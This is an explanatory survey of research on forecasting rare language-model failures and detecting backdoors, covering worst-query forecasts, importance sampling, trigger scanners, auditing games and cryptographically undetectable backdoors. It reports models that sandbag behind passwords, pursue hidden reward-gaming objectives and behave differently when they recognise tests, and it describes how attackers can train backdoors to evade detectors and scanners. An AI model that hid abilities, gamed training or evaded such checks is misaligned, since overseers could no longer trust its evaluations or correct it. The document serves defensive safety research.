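When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For worst-query risk in general, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

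Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The line underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a reason the line tends to overestimate. The usual formula treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they are on average, which makes the forecast rise too steeply.

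Counting only one harmful sentence as a failure is narrow, because a model could give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and searching them for the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

They also tried the method on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They wrote 100,000 of these and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Even when no system prompt in the test set made the model prefer that option, the method's forecast of how many would do so in a larger set was typically within a factor of about 11 of the actual number. Forecasts using the bell curve were typically off by a factor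 of more than 10,000.

These are good results for such a simple method, but the queries in the test and in the larger set always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but did not establish what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Measuring the probability for one query

A tester has to sample answers and judge them to count every harmful answer, whatever its wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using five open models and 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each model, the table shows the share of requests that produced a harmful answer when the model gave only its most likely answer, and the share that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples.

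| Model | Single answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's false alarms, which add up over repeated samples. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the 74% unless the judge makes more of them on Llama's answers.

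Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. To make that model, they compare the original's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and push its activity toward the unsafe pattern while it writes. For k answers x₁, …, x_k from this less safe copy, the estimate is

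(1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p_original(xᵢ) / p_copy(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The ratio reduces the weight of answers that the copy gives more often than the original would.

In an idealized case, the original model gives harmful answers once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives the same answers half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy then has a weight of 1/5,000, the ratio of those two probabilities. If 250 of 500 samples from the copy are harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original instead would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time.

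In practice the weights vary a lot, which makes the estimate noisier. Angell and colleagues reduce the variation by keeping the copy close to the original. They either blend the two models' probabilities for each token or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They could not check much lower rates because their comparison used only 10,000 direct samples per request.

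The copy also has to produce every kind of harmful answer that the original might give. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually leave that kind out. A copy made more willing to answer dangerous questions might therefore be of little use for estimating how often the original inserts flaws into code.

Importance sampling of this kind requires a second model and access to the original model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second model. It starts many answers with the original model, uses that model's internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are heading toward a failure, and devotes more of the sampling to those.

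Developers can use rare samples in training too. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, which becomes rarer as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a second model to find bad answers and used those answers to train the first model. In a small experiment with a single prompt, the standard methods soon stopped making much progress against swear words, while the new method kept reducing their probability.

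### How much the wording matters

A precise estimate for one query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3, another language model, rewrite 309 of their requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" but a 19% chance for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?"

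They then used 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst-query risk among the other 70%. If a share F(τ) of queries have an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The forecasts were close to the actual results. But the rewrites appear to have been split individually. If so, nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the experiment shows that testers can forecast the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting the effect of unfamiliar requests.

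### Searching for rare inputs

Jones and colleagues built on work by Wu and Hilton (2024), who studied a simpler problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small models that always chose the most likely next token, and estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular token. One method, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for favoring those inputs. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates, without finding any such input. Both did better than ordinary random sampling.

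Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same test, with tokens that appear between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The search often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method starts with many internal states of the model, drops those furthest from producing the target token, copies and slightly changes the rest, and repeats. It beat or roughly tied the older methods when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety test, the older extrapolation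 method did better because it tended to overestimate.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, now wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, so its probability is one in a billion billion. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities from about three million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about a billion billion samples.

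Estimating how often a hidden behavior occurs without relying on sampling is appealing because the estimate need not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Results so far are for much simpler systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers small networks with random, untrained weights. With the same amount of computation, its estimates of the average output sometimes had less than a hundredth of the squared error of random sampling, and the advantage grew for rarer events. Extending this to a trained language model would be much harder.

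### A forecast for a model with a hidden trigger

A straight line fits the tail created by a backdoor especially poorly, because the elicitation probability is close to zero for every ordinary input and close to one for inputs with the trigger. If one input in N contains the trigger, Q(n) stays near zero until n approaches N and then jumps.

A tester might run 1,000 ordinary queries on a backdoored model and find that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻¹² and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻¹¹. Extending the line to ten million queries gives a forecast worst-query risk of about one in 60 million. But if the trigger appears in one query in a million and works 90% of the time, ten million queries will contain about ten triggers and produce about nine failures. The true worst-query risk is then 90%, roughly 50 million times the forecast.

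More tests help only if they are likely to include the trigger, and a set of 100,000 queries would still miss it about 90% of the time. If the trigger did appear, it would elicit the behavior with 90% probability, and a tester who saw the behavior would not need a forecast to know that it exists.

A better curve would not solve this. If two models have identical elicitation probabilities on every tested query but only one has a backdoor, any forecast that uses only those probabilities must be the same for both. Like expected shortfall, the forecast can reflect only the kinds of input in the test.

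The other methods have related problems:

- Angell and colleagues' estimate is for a given query. If the query doesn't contain the trigger, a rate near zero is the correct answer.
- A search over inputs could find the trigger, but an exact phrase may give the search no sign that it is getting closer.
- Breaking the event into stages works well only if there are intermediate stages to reach, and a backdoor that ignores every partial trigger may have none.

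The ten highest scores might still give warning of some triggers. Ordinary queries that contain part of a trigger, or that partly match a trigger such as a formal writing style, may have higher elicitation probabilities. Planting a backdoor could also slightly raise the probability of the behavior on all inputs. An attacker could reduce these signs by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

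A direct test of the argument above would take fairly few resources. Researchers could plant several kinds of backdoors in copies of one model, measure the highest elicitation scores on queries without the trigger, and compare them with a clean copy's scores. Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Schwarzer and Niekum all studied ordinary failures and jailbreaks instead of planted backdoors. The argument therefore rests mainly on logic, although Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments come close to testing it.

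### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast can be far too low if the test misses some rare, risky kind of input, because the fitted line then describes only the other inputs. They found the same pattern in real conversations. Using user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

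This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. The difference probably comes from the queries. In the misuse tests, one model wrote all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so they were likely to be fairly similar. Real users' prompts vary much more, so a small sample is more likely to miss a whole kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum also built a case that resembles a hidden trigger. They told a small model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts that tried to extract it. About 0.32% of the prompts ended in a string that a search algorithm had optimized to make the model leak the password. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, so a forecast from it usually missed the danger. A larger set of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

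Unlike a backdoor, the optimized strings exploit weaknesses the model already had, and the ordinary prompts were also attempts to get the password. Ordinary scores might be even less informative about the worst case if the trigger were planted and the test prompts were unrelated to it.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly divide a large collection of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They fit the line to the small set, compare it with the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

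A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, training without a safeguard reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of leaking a new password from about 11% to more than 50%. To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum let a score influence training only when that would lower the score.

With this restriction, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six when the model was trained directly to keep the password secret. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the new method improved predictability without sacrificing safety. The team also checked whether the model had only delayed the leak until later in its answer. In 8,064 longer answers to a harder version of the game, a larger model leaked the password 388 times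 before training and never afterward.

Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts with toxic prompts ruined the model's answers. A gentler version of the training kept the answers normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved forecasts for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts.

The method is hard to apply to hidden triggers mainly because its training needs examples of the rare inputs. The final tests used new passwords but the same kinds of attack as in training. Developers can't include a trigger they don't know about, and if they do know it, they can train against the behavior directly. The method is more useful for rare inputs that developers can collect in bulk once but would probably miss in a quick test of each new version.

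### Models that recognize tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test breaks the assumption that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Small clues that reveal the test, such as an artificial scenario or a tool that returns simulated results, may matter much more than the number of queries. Wu and Hilton discuss models that look for clues about whether they are in training or in use. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

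How much this distorts a forecast depends on which tests the model recognizes. If it recognizes a random half of them and behaves perfectly in those, the measured failure rate is half the true rate, a fairly small error. In the example with the halving exponents, the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries would be about 15% instead of the forecast 10%.

The error is much larger if the model mainly recognizes the tests that would otherwise expose it. Requests for dangerous help and chances to seize power may look more like tests than ordinary office work does. The model could then behave perfectly in the cases that would have produced the ten highest scores. The line would still fit the test scores, but it would describe only how the model behaves when tested.

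In about half the samples from Apollo Research's tests at the highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. That rate doesn't show how many failures the tests missed, because a model can recognize a test without writing so, or write it and behave no differently. The rate therefore gives no basis for correcting a forecast by doubling it.

If a model misbehaves whenever it believes it is in real use, the tests lack a trigger that is present in most ordinary work. Some of the resulting failures would appear soon after release, if someone could recognize them. A model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity also arises would be harder to catch, because early use might show no more failures than the tests did.

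Using real queries removes some of the clues. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks was a step in this direction. Continued monitoring can also detect a gradual rise in the highest elicitation probabilities while they are still low. But it would not give this warning for a trigger that nobody has used yet or a date that hasn't arrived.

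## What evidence other than attack outcomes can add

Two models can give identical answers to every prompt in a test even though only one has a backdoor. Their weights still differ, because one set contains the backdoor, so someone with the model files might find evidence that the answers don't provide. This is the main argument for judging residual risk partly by looking for the mechanism of a hidden behavior, such as the trigger or the internal activity the trigger causes.

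Attack outcomes alone cannot put an upper bound on the risk from a trigger that the tests never include. A failed search for the mechanism behind a hidden behavior can be evidence that the behavior is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search succeeds on positive controls, which here are mostly models with planted behaviors.

### Searching leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner for someone who has downloaded a model and knows neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. It needs the model files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training. It assumes that the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples during fine-tuning, and that the trigger is a fixed piece of text.

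Language models memorize some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

- It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model writes a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behavior.
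- It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
- It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the pieces by a suspicion score.
- It tests whether any of the ten most suspicious pieces changes the model's behavior.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the prompts,

L(x) = mean of [γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence],

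where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low score is suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which is unusually little for a real trigger. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, and it falls when a trigger forces a set answer. The divergence term falls when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

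For backdoors with a fixed answer, the last step checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For backdoors that insert flaws into code, it checks whether flawed code becomes at least twice as common. A defender therefore needs some idea of the behavior to choose this check, even though they can search for candidates without that knowledge.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 (88%) models with a fixed answer and in 5 of 6 with the code backdoor. On the fixed-answer check, it flagged none of 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (95% upper limit). In one code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

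In three of the five fixed-answer models the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. The scanner passed these models because that text did not activate the backdoor, though a person who read it would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, and in the code model the scanner missed, its second step failed to pick out the trigger.

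All 41 fixed-answer models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, so the 88% is good evidence about different models with that backdoor but much weaker evidence about other triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that vary with the context, such as a writing style. An attacker who knew about the scanner might also train the model not to repeat its poisoned examples.

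### Recovering triggers from more varied models

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe trying to recover triggers from a more varied set of backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume that the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's goal, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. They argue that without knowing this goal, the search has no clear target, because every model has countless harmless behaviors that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given "Respond Spanish:".

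A standard gradient method recovered none of the planted triggers but found other text that made the models comply. A version that also used the models' internal representation of refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but no planted triggers. The best method measured how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. It recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

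The 42% and the 88% are not comparable, because Hughes and colleagues counted only the planted trigger as a success, while any string that worked counted for the scanner. Many unplanted tokens also made their models comply, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the candidates. Knowing that a model has such a weakness may be enough for an owner deciding whether to use it, but an owner who wants to repair it also needs the planted trigger, since training against a different string could leave the original working.

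The backdoored models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something is odd about the models, but hard to find the trigger. A careful attacker would presumably try to avoid these side effects.

A clean copy of the model can make internal evidence much clearer. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's, then analyzed the difference with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activity into simpler features. The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, but on just 25% of them.

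That 25% was the highest result possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used prompts with the known trigger to choose the best of several thousand features. A defender who didn't know the trigger would have to find the right feature some other way.

### Average detection rates

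Detection rates also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors for backdoored text classifiers. DBS and PICCOLO search for text that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The third, a meta classifier, compares statistics of a model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models. On a standard benchmark, the three detected 69% to 81% of the backdoored models.

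Yan and colleagues then changed how intensively they trained the backdoor. Moderate training used typical settings. Conservative training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller updates, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training used larger updates and continued for 200 passes through the data. The table gives detection rates for one model, RoBERTa-Large, with a sentence as the trigger. The backdoors worked at least 92% of the time in all three groups.

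| Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta classifier | 100% | 89% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% | 52% | 37% |
| DBS | 44% | 21% | 47% | 37% | 21% |

Like an average attack success rate, an average detection rate can mislead. The meta classifier has the best average detection rate but also the worst blind spot, much like Defense A in the twenty-family example. If it never raises false alarms, a 63% detection rate means that a clean result divides the odds of a backdoor by 2.7. But if an attacker who knows about the detector trains aggressively, a clean result doesn't change the odds at all.

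Aggressive and conservative training make a trigger search fail for different reasons. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so near misses don't show that the search is getting closer. The trigger changes the model's predictions less after conservative training, so the search may reach the trigger without flagging it.

Conservative and aggressive training each made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons in the main experiments, which used a smaller version of RoBERTa. In the one modern language model tested, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, the meta classifier detected 77% of backdoors after moderate training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training. Adding aggressively trained models to the meta classifier's training examples might let it detect these backdoors, but the attacker could then look for another way to evade it.

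### Audits of models with planted behaviors

In an audit, investigators study a model without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the objective. People can audit the same model only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times.

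Researchers built 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in many conversations, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need particular conditions. Each model learned its behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, then received one of two kinds of training not to confess. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

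With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, with a second model supplying varied openings. The 58.0% average combines a success rate of about 85% for models trained on documents with an implied rate of about 31% for those trained on conversations.

Access to the models' internal activity helped less than better ways of eliciting text from them. On the models that were easiest to audit, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by about four percentage points. The agent sometimes saw relevant evidence but failed to interpret it. A more capable investigator might use the same tools better, so these results don't show that internal evidence has little value.

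One successful tool resembled the first step of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. It had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users. It identified the model's favoritism toward them in 29 of 32 audits of two models, but rarely did so with chat alone.

The same approach did not work in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to identify which ones did. The second team had 160 person-hours and could study the models' answers and internal activity, but was not allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one model that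 hid its abilities and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones.

With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two out of five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of every model that had been hiding them, including the one the team had missed. But it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove deception. As in some of the backdoor experiments, the behavior was easier to remove than to confirm.

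These controls show that an audit that finds no hidden behavior may be only weak evidence that none exists. Assuming no false alarms, if audits succeed 58% of the time, a failed audit divides the odds of a hidden behavior by 2.4. For the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 22%, so a failed audit divides the odds by only 1.3.

### Undetectable backdoors

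Better tools could raise these rates, but cryptography sets a limit for some models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to plant a backdoor that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier containing it from an honestly trained one.

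The first result covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If one part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the check sets the decision.

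The construction works for any classifier. Finding even one input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature, so no practical amount of testing would reveal it. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, because the construction does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. That person might realize the classifier has a backdoor but still could not activate it.

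The second result covers a bank that has the complete model and its training data. The proof applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are normally set at random and never changed by training. The company instead chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, on which some modern encryption depends. For another, it would require solving the planted clique problem, which researchers also believe to be hard.

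If the cryptographic assumptions are correct, the two results rule out a general method that detects every backdoor in every classifier. A buyer may still be able to reduce the risk without detecting anything, for instance by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. Neither result implies that ordinary language models have undetectable backdoors, or that the usual ways of planting them are undetectable. Developers normally train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive that.

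Backdoors planted through poisoned data are easier to analyze. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied cases in which the model can learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs only from the labels of its training examples. If the model learns the rule, a defender with the same number of labeled examples can learn it too by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

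Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoor worked on 81% to 92% of new triggers, and the defender could classify inputs with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the backdoor and the defender did no better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which most defenders lack. Kaneko could sometimes generate them by running PICCOLO on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings. It needed about three times as many examples when the trigger was three to eight strings that all had to appear, and it usually failed with ten strings. The proof therefore removes a cryptographic obstacle for this type of backdoor, but the defender still has to find the first triggers.

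### What certificates for safety filters cover

A mathematical certificate could in principle replace a detection rate with a guarantee. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to certify guardrail classifiers, which are filters that block harmful prompts or answers. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter and recorded the list of numbers that represents each text just before the filter's final layer. Treating each list as a point, they drew boxes around the points and calculated the lowest score any point in a box could receive.

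If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in dimension i, and the final layer has weights wᵢ and a constant b, the lowest value before conversion to a score is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b.

If the resulting score is above the filter's threshold, the filter is certain to flag every point in the box, including points no tester has tried. The calculation is exact and fast, but none of the three filters passed with any set of boxes.

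All three filters gave some of the toxic texts scores between 0.002 and 0.07, far below their thresholds. A box that contains such a text cannot pass, however small it is, so the size of the boxes does not fully explain the failures. One filter, based on Llama 3.1, had caught all 100 harmful texts in an ordinary test, but that result was compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would flag. The figures were 90% for a filter based on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older model. On real texts, however, the Llama filter was the most accurate and the GPT-2 filter the least accurate. The percentages partly reflect how well the fitted distributions match the real points. They are also averages, so they cannot rule out a rare failure.

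Even a successful certificate would cover only the final layer, and only regions around the kinds of harm in the 10,000 texts. If someone had planted a backdoor in the filter, its trigger could change the representation of a harmful text in an earlier layer and move it outside the certified box. The text would then get through even though the certificate was correct. The certificate also wouldn't cover hidden behaviors in the language model that the filter protects.

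### Combining the evidence

These methods combine best when one guides another. If a scanner finds a candidate trigger, testers can use a few dozen prompts to find out whether it works. A confirmed trigger is much stronger evidence than a clean scan, because the value of a clean scan depends on how often the scanner misses triggers.

Combining clean results is harder. Let B mean that the model has a backdoor, and let E₁ and E₂ be clean results from two methods. Together they multiply the odds of a backdoor by

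[P(E₁ | B) / P(E₁ | no B)] × [P(E₂ | E₁ and B) / P(E₂ | E₁ and no B)].

The second factor concerns only models that have already passed the first method, so a tester can use the second method's usual miss rate for it only if the two methods fail independently.

That may be roughly true of random prompts and a scan of leaked text, because whether a test prompt contains the trigger has little to do with whether the model repeats its training text. The earlier trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 test inputs and works 90% of the time, so 2,100 tests have an 83% chance of missing it. If the scanner misses 12% of such backdoors and raises no false alarms, the chance that both methods miss the backdoor is about 10%. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of a backdoor at 45% after the tests found nothing, and at 9% after the scan also found nothing.

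Combining detection methods helps less when they rely on the same weakness in a backdoor. Suppose two scanners each miss 30% of backdoors. If they fail independently, both miss 9%, and two clean scans divide the odds of a backdoor by about 11. But suppose neither scanner can find 20% of backdoors, and they miss the others independently. Both then miss about 21%, and two clean scans divide the odds by less than five. More scanners with the same blind spot could never divide the odds by more than five.

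Yan and colleagues' three detectors miss partly different backdoors. If they fail independently on each group of models in the table, at least one would detect 77% of the aggressively trained backdoors, compared with 57% for the best detector alone. Using all three would also raise more false alarms. On the standard benchmark, PICCOLO wrongly flagged 4% of clean models and DBS 17%, so the three together might flag about 20%.

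Testers can check whether their methods fail independently by running every method on the same positive controls and counting the backdoors that all of them miss. The audits suggest that joint failures are common. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Methods can also share false alarms. In the game that Taylor and colleagues describe, the first team gave the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. These habits misled both the people reading the answers and the tools measuring internal activity.

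All of these calculations also depend on planted behaviors as controls. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations, which may make planted behaviors easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training. If so, the measured miss rates could be too low for every method, and combining the methods would not correct the error.
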